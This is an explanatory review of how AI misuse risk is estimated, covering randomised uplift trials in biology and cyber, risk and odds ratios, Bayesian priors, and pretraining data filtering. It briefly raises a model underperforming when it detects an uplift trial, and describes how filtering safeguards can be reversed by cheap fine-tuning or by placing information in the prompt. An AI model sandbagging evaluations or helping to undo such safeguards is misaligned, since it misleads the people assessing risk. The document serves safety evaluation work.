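# Combining knowledge of how AI models acquire dangerous capabilities with the results of uplift trials

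## What uplift, mechanism and prior mean here

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer technical questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and some of the answers could help a person who wants to do harm. Misuse risk is the likelihood and severity of harm that people cause on purpose with a model's help. Developers and governments estimate it partly through dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model would enable a particular kind of person to do. The most direct is the uplift trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work on a task with or without the model, then compare the results. Such trials are few and slow, and many are small, so anyone judging misuse risk also relies on beliefs held before the trial, including beliefs about how the model acquired its abilities and how it uses them.

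Written tests and trials can lead to different conclusions about how much a model helps. According to METR, which evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties in early 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that frontier models score around 52% on a virology test where experts score about 22%. Yet *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had only the internet with novices who also had then-current models, and found no significant difference in how many completed a sequence of laboratory tasks.

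Somebody still has to decide how risky the model is, usually before another trial can finish. Anthropic has said it adopted safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Improving performance on its evaluations had been enough to take away that confidence, even without proof that the model could provide such help.

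### Uplift, and compared with what

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm. A model that explains a procedure well may not meet this definition, because its user may still lack the materials, laboratory or hands-on skill to carry it out. An evaluation therefore needs a threat model, which is a description of who might misuse the model, for what purpose and with what resources.

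Uplift is how much access to an AI model changes a person's success at a task, compared with having the same resources without the model. Measured uplift therefore depends on what the model is compared with. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measures a non-expert's gain over public tools alone, such as an ordinary search engine (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead tested whether the developer's new model helped novices with a planning task more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. A model could easily beat a search engine and still add nothing to what people can get from a competitor's model, and those two findings would support different decisions.

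Some writers use "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) complains that OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, has used it to mean a change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human user involved. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), it means a change in score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The *Principles and Guidelines* paper prefers "treatment effect", on the grounds that "uplift" presumes improvement. The point is fair, but "uplift" remains the usual term. The definition above allows negative uplift, which a model can produce by giving confident bad advice.

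### Risk ratio against risk difference

Two numbers commonly express the result of a trial. The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it, so that 1 means no uplift. The risk difference subtracts the rate without the model from the rate with it and gives the answer in percentage points. ("Risk" is a leftover from medicine, where the thing counted is usually an illness.)

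In a hypothetical trial, 100 novices have the model and 100 don't. Four succeed with the model and one succeeds without it. The risk ratio is 4, which sounds alarming, but the risk difference is only three percentage points, and 96 of the 100 people with the model still failed. If the task were easier, so that 75 succeeded with the model and 60 without it, the ratio would fall to 1.25 and the difference would rise to 15 percentage points.

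Whether a result looks worrying can depend on whether uplift is measured as a ratio of success rates or as a difference in percentage points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio as the main measure because it has no units and so allows comparison between tasks. It offers a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that should concern a safety assessor. METR, discussing what a future trial might find, gives 15 percentage points as its example of a larger uplift. These two thresholds rarely match. If 1% of people succeed unaided, a fivefold increase is a gain of four points, while a gain of 15 points is a sixteenfold increase. If 30% succeed unaided, a gain of 15 points is a ratio of just 1.5, and a fivefold increase is impossible because it would exceed 100%. Reporting the success rates with and without AI avoids this problem, because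 readers can calculate either measure from them.

Which of them matters for a decision depends on the threat model. If a thousand people attempted each of the two imaginary tasks, the model would add about 30 successes on the hard one and 150 on the easy one. The 30 might still matter more if success at the hard task could lead to mass casualties. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes the related point that states and other well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms, because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement for them could matter more in absolute terms.

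Another problem is that the ratio is infinite if nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. That is sensible in principle, but in a small trial an infinite ratio can arise by chance. If one novice in twenty could manage the task unaided, a control group of twenty would still contain no successes about 36% of the time.

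Uplift can also be reported as an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a risk ratio. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. Odds are successes divided by failures, so an odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the corresponding risk ratio, and is much larger when success is common. If 20% of people succeeded without the model, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% succeeded with it, a risk ratio of 2.7.

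### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The imaginary trial with one success against four shows why a trial result can seldom be interpreted on its own. If the model made no difference, at least four of five successes among 200 people would still fall in the group using the model about 18% of the time. Someone who already had good reason to expect a large uplift will read the result as confirmation, while someone who expected none can attribute it to chance. Bayesian reasoning, a standard way of revising probabilities as evidence arrives, makes those expectations explicit.

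The prior is the set of probabilities a person gives to different sizes of uplift before taking the trial's data into account. The likelihood is how probable those data would be if a particular size of uplift were the true one. The posterior is the revised set of probabilities, which gives more weight than the prior did to sizes that would have made the observed result probable and less to sizes that would have made it surprising.

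A small trial may leave the posterior close to the prior. If the unaided success rate is exactly 1%, a true threefold uplift would produce four successes among 100 aided people about 17% of the time, and a true fivefold uplift would do so about 18% of the time. Someone who thought threefold uplift twice as likely as fivefold before seeing four successes should therefore still think it nearly twice as likely afterwards.

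Priors in this field are sometimes on record. Before Hong and colleagues had results, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. These figures give only a central guess for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates. A full prior would also include how likely the forecasters thought other ratios were, such as 1 or 5. METR reports that the outcome led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, which amounts to updating from a prior to a posterior without a formal calculation.

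If a prior rests on a hunch, the posterior from a small trial will mostly reflect that hunch. Evidence about how a model does what it does is one way to give the prior a better basis.

### Two things called mechanism

People who run trials and people who study the insides of models both talk about mechanisms, and they mean different things.

For trialists, the mechanism is the user pathway, the steps by which a model's answer does or doesn't lead to the user's success. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to write down this pathway before they collect data, starting with a feature of the AI, then the user's interaction with it, an intermediate process and the outcome. For example, the model might make up for missing expertise or speed up feedback. The paper argues that nobody can interpret a null result without such an account. The evidence for the pathway comes from chat logs, screen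 recordings and interviews.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, by Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), "mechanism" refers to something inside the model. They point out that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts. The internal mechanism, in this sense, is how a capability arises in training and how the model carries it out. Researchers study it by examining training data, recording the numerical activity inside the network as it produces an answer, and altering that activity to see what changes.

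The two kinds of explanation support different forecasts. If a trial finds no uplift because participants never learned to ask useful questions, a better interface or a week's practice could change the result with no change to the model. If it finds none because the model had memorised standard answers and failed on problems that departed from them, practice would help much less, and a forecaster would need to watch how the next model is trained.

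A benchmark score shows that a model can answer a set of questions but not how, so it is not a mechanism in either sense. Lee and colleagues recall a well-known problem from language research, involving a popular type of test that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Models could often get the answer right from only one of the two sentences, because the way people had written the questions gave it away. Their scores were therefore poor evidence of reasoning about the relation between the sentences. A score of 52% on a virology test could likewise reflect either an ability that carries over to unfamiliar problems or familiarity with material close to the test, and telling which requires further evidence.

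Internal evidence also has several problems, according to Lee and colleagues. Altering one internal feature often disturbs other behaviour, the same alteration works on some inputs and fails on similar ones, and several different features may appear to explain the same behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that researchers may gain false confidence if they analyse some of a model's circuits while the dangerous behaviour sits in a part nobody has examined.

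### Four links between a model and a result

For a model to help somebody succeed at a difficult task, four things have to go right.

1. Ability: the model has the capability in question.
2. Elicitation: the user's prompts and tools, or further training of the model, draw the capability out.
3. Recognition: the user can tell good advice from bad and follows the good.
4. Execution: the user carries the advice out, which in a laboratory calls for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing.

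Internal evidence bears directly on ability but only partly on elicitation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators with access to a model's internals can uncover dangerous capabilities that they would miss entirely by typing in prompts and reading the replies. But internal evidence cannot establish whether a novice would ever find the prompt that elicits such a capability. Elicitation can also fail because of the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises the possibility that a model will underperform if it detects that it is in an uplift trial. Internal evidence reveals almost nothing about recognition and execution, because those depend on the person.

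A trial measures all four links at once. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes uplift trials as measuring joint human-AI performance, and METR says its trial captured the combination of the model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it. Measuring this combination is a trial's great strength, because misuse would involve the same combination, but it also makes the result hard to extrapolate.

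Some invented numbers make the difficulty plain. Say that a model has the needed ability on 90% of the problems in a task, that users draw it out 60% of the time, that they recognise and follow the good advice in half of those cases, and that they manage the physical work in a fifth of what remains. Multiplied together, those give a success rate of 5.4%. A second model has the ability on only 30% of problems, but its users do better, at 90%, 80% and 25% on the remaining links. That also comes to 5.4%. A trial that recorded only final success could not tell these cases apart, yet they have different futures. A perfect successor to the first model would raise success only to 6%, because the obstacles lie with the users. A successor to the second that had the ability on 90% of problems would triple it, to about 16%. Knowing something about ability from another source would help to tell which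 case one was in. (The sum ignores people who would have succeeded without the model, and real links are not so tidy.)

Trial design can partly separate the links. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows what the model can do without a user, although the result still depends on how well the researchers prompt the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that future evaluations separately measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Trials that score a written plan, such as those by Gupta and colleagues and in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, do not measure physical execution, so the effect could be large in such a trial and small at the bench.

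### The missing combination

Misuse assessments do not yet regularly use internal evidence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* lists automated tests, red-teaming (experts playing the adversary) and uplift trials as the three principal methods, and all of them judge a model by its outputs or by what people do with it. Developers who weigh several kinds of evidence together tend to do so by judgement. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, calls its trial "one piece of evidence" in an overall assessment.

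Related work uses more formal methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked causes with a probability attached to each link, and notes that assessors can update them as data arrive from benchmarks, red-teaming and real incidents. It also finds no consensus on what counts as state of the art in AI risk modelling, although the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for state-of-the-art methods. The closest worked example is probably *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which builds such a network for cyberattacks. It uses benchmark performance as its indicator of what a model can do, and its calculation does not include how the model does it.

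A limited search of preprints and the web found no published assessment that formally combines evidence about a model's internal mechanism with the results of an uplift trial, though a developer may have an unpublished one. Combining them therefore means using methods that researchers developed for other purposes: randomised trials, studies of how models learn and compute, and Bayesian calculations that use one kind of evidence to adjust conclusions drawn from the other.

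## What randomised uplift trials have found

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves demanding biology. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 and described the trial as the largest and longest of its kind in a physical laboratory. The other trials discussed below either involved far fewer people or took place at a computer.

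### The Active Site trial

Most participants were undergraduates, and nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques could join. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task but no method, and they could repeat a task as often as they liked. The five tasks together model a viral reverse-genetics workflow, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, and three of them form its core. The organisers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody made anything dangerous.

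Everyone first took the same four-hour course in using language models. A random draw then put 77 people in a group with access to models and 76 in an internet group without them. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 after their release in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block hazardous answers, so those filters can't explain a poor result. The internet group could not use any language models, including the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. The trial therefore measures uplift over an internet without AI, which is not quite the internet most people now use. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before handing them over, so the assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

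Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Taken at face value, the models slightly reduced the completion rate, but the data are also compatible with a true ratio well above 2 or far below 1. If one more person had succeeded with a model and one fewer without, the ratio would have been 1.23.

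By contrast, people with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, according to figures from Hong and colleagues and Active Site.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Preparatory skills task | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Core task: cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
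| Second core task | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Follow-on measurement task | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in the laboratory) came closest, with a gap of 13.6 percentage points and a P value of 0.059, against the threshold of 0.05 that the researchers had set. The P value here is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. When Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates rose to 79.7% and 62.5%, and the P value fell to 0.025.

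A significant difference in success at cell culture therefore exists only among the smaller set of participants who stayed, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. Participants stayed or left after being randomly assigned, so those who stayed may differ between the two groups in ways that randomisation cannot correct. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only a benefit, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks. The difference in speed is somewhat better evidence that the models helped. Among all 153 participants, those with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, with an interval from one to eleven days, but the same comparison showed no significant difference on any other task.

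The researchers also split four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the last step of the second core task. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who never starts a task is missing from all its later steps, so an early lead carries forward. A separate regression avoids this problem by scoring each person once per task, according to the furthest step they reached. It estimated an 81% to 96% probability that the models helped, depending on the task. That is decent evidence that the models helped people get further through the tasks, but not that they helped people finish them.

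### The pooled estimate, and two limits of 2.62

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They had not preregistered this analysis. The model estimates a skill level for each person, and a difficulty level and an effect of AI access for each task. It assumes that the five effects are similar, so it pulls estimates based on few successes towards the average of the rest. The main result depends on nine successes, while the pooled result uses 765 outcomes, one for each person on each task.

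For the full core sequence, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of the same sort, including one that was not in the trial, it gives 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. Given the model, its prior and the data, the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside the credible interval. The prior was deliberately vague; it kept the estimates within a reasonable range and carried no information about how the AI models work.

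The estimates of 0.79 and 1.42 have the same upper limit, 2.62, by coincidence. The 0.79 estimate is for completing all three core tasks and involves no pooling. The 1.42 estimate is for a single typical task and depends on the Bayesian model's assumptions, above all that five tasks are enough to show how much the effect varies between tasks. Hong and colleagues are referring to this pooled estimate when they write that average uplift on a task is unlikely to exceed about 2.6. Neither limit applies to uplift on a complete real-world project, because the trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks together.

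### Why the trial says little about moderate uplift

The researchers designed the trial expecting many more people to succeed. Based on pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of producing a significant result if the true effect was as large as expected. The internet group's actual success rate was about a third of what they had expected.

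When successes are this rare, a few lucky or unlucky people can decide the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would have meant about 12.3% succeeding with models instead of 6.6%, and an odds ratio of 3 about 17.4%. So if the models had nearly doubled a novice's chances, a trial like this one would have missed it almost two times in three. A standard calculation suggests that a 90% chance of detecting such an effect would require roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

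The trial rules out some large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues offered a fivefold increase as the smallest that should concern a safety assessor. That would have meant about 25 successes among the 77 people with models, and there were four. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

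The trial's planners expected a risk ratio of about 2.1 and a gain of 21.6 percentage points. The results are compatible with that ratio, which lies inside the interval from 0.24 to 2.62, but not with that gain, which is well above the interval from −9.9 to 6.9 points. The two scales give different answers because the work turned out to be so much harder than expected that even doubling the success rate would have added only six or seven points. The trial is therefore more reassuring about the absolute number of novices who succeed than about the ratio, at least for tasks this hard and models this old.

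### A ten-person pilot and the choice of task

An easier task would have produced more successes, but a task can also be too easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico tried to get laboratory bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. None of them had done this kind of work before. Five, chosen at random, used OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five used the internet alone.

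Three of the five people with the model succeeded at the first attempt, against one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the model group would occur by chance about 26% of the time. With one success in the control group, all five people with the model would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. After a second attempt, the model group had four successes. The paper reports three for the control group but describes only two, one at each attempt.

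Another problem with treating the pilot as a measurement of uplift is that an expert offered help to participants in either group when they got stuck. This let them continue, but it probably narrowed any gap between the groups, since the group with more difficulties would have received more help. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the comparison was too small to yield a significant result, and call their findings consistent with uplift.

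They concluded that people without AI could mostly manage the task, and that a good uplift trial needs a task that few or none of the control group can finish. But in the larger trial, by Hong and colleagues, almost nobody finished the sequence, with or without a model, which is why the main result is so imprecise. A task that hard is useful for detecting a dramatic effect but not for measuring a moderate one.

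The pilot's suggestion to split the work into segments looks more useful. Participants would attempt every segment even if they had failed the one before, so each person would supply several results and researchers could see where the model helped. The step-by-step records in the larger trial provide only some of this information, because people who failed early often never reached the later steps.

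Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because people and settings vary too much. They prefer detailed descriptions of what participants do. Ten participants are too few for a formal test, but random assignment is designed to handle variation between people. Descriptions without a comparison of success rates also don't provide an estimate of the size of the uplift, which risk assessors need.

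### Written and computer-based tasks

The effects look much bigger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. ("In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" knowledge can be used for good or harm.) People with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than people with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

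The study had two parts. In the first, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, with models on one task and without them on the next. In the second, 47 people who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python worked on longer coding problems, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to have models or not. The alternation in the first part was not random, but it had the advantage of comparing people with themselves. Much of the evidence on written questions comes from those ten people, and some of them may have used what they learned from a model on later tasks without one. That would make the measured uplift too small.

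The results have a few other limitations. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found questions from two of the public tests online. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also answered. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison partly reflects the time limit.

It is also unclear whether 4.16 is a risk ratio. Zhang and colleagues say that the largest increase in performance, on a test on human pathogens, was about fourfold. An average over all the tests should not exceed the largest single increase, so the overall figure may be an odds ratio or come from a statistical model on some other scale. If it were an odds ratio and the control group had answered 15% of questions correctly, the model group would have answered about 42% correctly, a risk ratio of 2.8.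 That would still be large, and higher than the ratio for any task in the Active Site trial.

Developers also run trials before releasing a model, and these tend to be small. In the trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and their written plans were graded on 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The developer, Reflection, reports that the study is not statistically significant. Reflection also left out one person who did not finish, whereas Hong and colleagues counted everyone who dropped out as a failure. Counting dropouts is safer because it keeps the groups as they were randomly assigned.

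Other developers publish their trials in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift for novices on acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's later system cards include an uplift trial in virology for Claude Opus 4.5 and one in "creative biology" for Claude Opus 4.6.

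Both laboratory trials recruited novices, so they cannot show how much AI helps people who already have expertise. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judges that the model gives limited uplift to people who otherwise could not develop chemical or biological weapons, but is uncertain how much it might speed up those with existing expertise.

### A trial in offensive cyber

The only trial here that matches Active Site's in size concerned computer security. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a trial in which 157 people worked on a range of cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers.

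Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that participants generally struggled even with AI, that the uplift was not statistically significant, and that people almost never solved the harder challenges. These results resemble those of the laboratory trial, and the same warning applies, because a challenge that hardly anyone in either group solves reveals little about moderate uplift.

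By June 2026 the same RAND team had reached a much more worrying conclusion after comparing human performance with that of AI agents, which carry out a series of actions themselves instead of advising a person. Sperisen and colleagues found that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more accessible than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. The study shows how quickly the earlier null result could become a poor guide to what a novice can achieve, although it was not an uplift trial.

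### Why written tasks show large uplift and laboratory tasks do not yet

Participants in both the Active Site trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues had much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so a difference in models is unlikely to explain the different results. Chance alone is not a very convincing explanation either, because the lower limit in the computer-based study, 2.63, is just above both of the laboratory upper limits, which are 2.62. This comparison is only rough, since one study measured accuracy on questions and the other measured completion of tasks.

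The usual explanation is that laboratory work is physical. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may provide substantially more uplift for digital analysis than for physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a short commentary on the two studies, concludes that the cognitive barriers to dangerous biology are breaking down faster than the physical ones.

That is probably right, but difficult handwork alone cannot make a large risk ratio small. Suppose 20% of people can work out a sound plan with the internet alone and 80% can with a model, and that in both groups a quarter of those with a sound plan manage to carry it out. The success rates are then 5% and 20%. The difference has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 15, but the ratio is still 4.

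Something other than physical difficulty must push the ratio towards 1. People without the model may already be finding good enough instructions. If 70% of the internet group and 80% of the model group had a sound plan, the same physical difficulty would give success rates of 17.5% and 20%, a ratio of 1.14. Or the model's advice may fail where people most need it, so having a better plan makes little difference.

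The laboratory trial shows signs of both. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture without any AI, which suggests that ordinary online sources cover that task reasonably well. On the second core task, the models often gave wrong answers, and people with access to them did no better than those without. The computer-based study drew its questions from tests meant to be difficult even for specialists. For such questions, an internet search is less likely to be enough and a strong model has more to add.

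Differences in scoring widen the contrast between written tests and the laboratory trial. Someone taking a written test can submit the model's answer more or less as it stands and score the point if it is right, whereas in the laboratory they have to act on the answer and keep several days of work free of serious mistakes. A written test also yields many scored answers from each participant, so it can measure an effect fairly precisely with few people, but the main outcome of the laboratory trial was a single pass or fail per person after eight weeks.

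Participants in RAND's cyber trial gained no significant advantage, even though breaking into a computer network takes no manual skill. This result is hard to explain by dividing tasks neatly into digital and physical ones. It may be better to divide them by whether the user has to carry out a long series of steps or can simply hand in what the model produces. This would also fit Sperisen and colleagues' findings about agents, since an agent takes over many of the steps at which the novices failed.

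A possible counterpart in biology, described in *From Protocol to Pipette*, is a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. This would remove much of the physical difficulty that held back participants in the Active Site trial and make the results on written tasks more relevant. The commentary describes this arrangement as relatively unexplored and calls for a controlled experiment with physical outcomes.

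Newer laboratory results may take a while to arrive. Active Site has committed to repeating its trial as models and users change, but a search found no published repeat. Reflection says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

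## What is known about how models acquire dangerous capabilities

Until researchers publish uplift trials of newer models, forecasters can learn something from evidence about what models know, which training data they learned it from, and whether that knowledge can be removed. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models small enough to train several times, and much of it concerns harmless knowledge, such as general medicine, that stands in for dangerous knowledge.

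A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. The developer runs a huge quantity of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting each next token (a word or part of a word). The loss measures the model's prediction errors, so a lower loss on medical text means the model predicts that text better. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of text, usually to change how the model behaves.

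### Leaving the text out

Researchers can find out whether an ability depends on text about a particular subject by training two models in the same way, except that they filter that subject out of one model's data. They then test both models on that subject and on others. Because the researchers control the difference between the models, the comparison shows cause and effect, much as a randomized trial does.

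O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered writing about biological threats out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. They searched every document for terms typical of such writing (about 6,000, according to EleutherAI's plainer account of the work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*). The stricter of their two filters discarded any document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and reinstated those that looked harmless.

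The researchers measured the effect of filtering with a public multiple-choice test of harmless biology, which serves as a proxy for knowledge an attacker might want. They found that it was easy to score above chance without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing and just over 50% for the unfiltered model. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

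Anthropic's results were less dramatic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because guessing would score 25% and filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points the model scored above guessing. The drop is well outside the margin of error, but the unfiltered model knew little about these subjects, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a more knowledgeable model.

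Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how the effect of filtering training data changes with model size. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, using models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They blanked out individual medical tokens, whereas earlier researchers had discarded whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation, and it scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Discarding whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold reduction in computation. Both methods worked better on larger models.

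Two other studies found the same trend in different settings. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The performance gap on the removed subjects widened with size, while the gap on everything else stayed small. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models' predictions of the effects of mutations matched laboratory measurements, using rank correlation.

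The protein experiment gives a rare estimate of how much a model can gain on a subject from size alone, without the relevant data. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered version and 0.071 for the filtered version. The filtered version therefore improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered one, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins, it improved 99% as much. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the difference between sizes could be due to chance, and protein models are very different from chatbots. Still, the result suggests that general learning improves performance on a missing subject somewhat, but not enough to replace the missing data.

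Filtering also has practical difficulties, including high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the remaining data, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a broader filter lets less dangerous text through but removes more text that is useful for other things. In its experiment on Wikipedia, the narrow filter removed articles on biology, and the broad one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The paper instead proposes confining the unwanted knowledge to one part of the network during training, so that developers can remove that part afterwards.

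### How lasting the ignorance is

A model trained on filtered data can still learn the missing material through fine-tuning. The models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted such fine-tuning for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. However, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100 at current prices, and found that about $80 of computing time restored the lost performance of their own largest model.

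Both figures apply to an attacker who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be the real obstacle, and note that the proxy test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. Data is a much smaller obstacle for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Whether filtering keeps an ability out of someone's reach therefore depends on the threat model, particularly on whether that person could assemble the data and run the training.

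Models that lack a capability can also differ in how much training they need to acquire it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also interleaved training steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. At one billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Both models would have looked ignorant of medicine in an ordinary test, despite this difference.

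Someone can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the filtered models those questions with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. This is a serious weakness now that many models can search the web, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering needs to be combined with other safeguards.

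It is less clear that the result implies uplift. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract, so a person with the abstract would hardly need the model. O'Brien and colleagues themselves expect little uplift where people could use the same search tool directly. The more important case is a user who doesn't know what to look for or can't understand what they find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes that human experts are better than outsiders at searching for answers in their own field. The paper reports no known direct test of whether large models that know a field are also better at searching in it. Such a test would compare ignorant and knowledgeable models on complex, realistic tasks, with search available to both.

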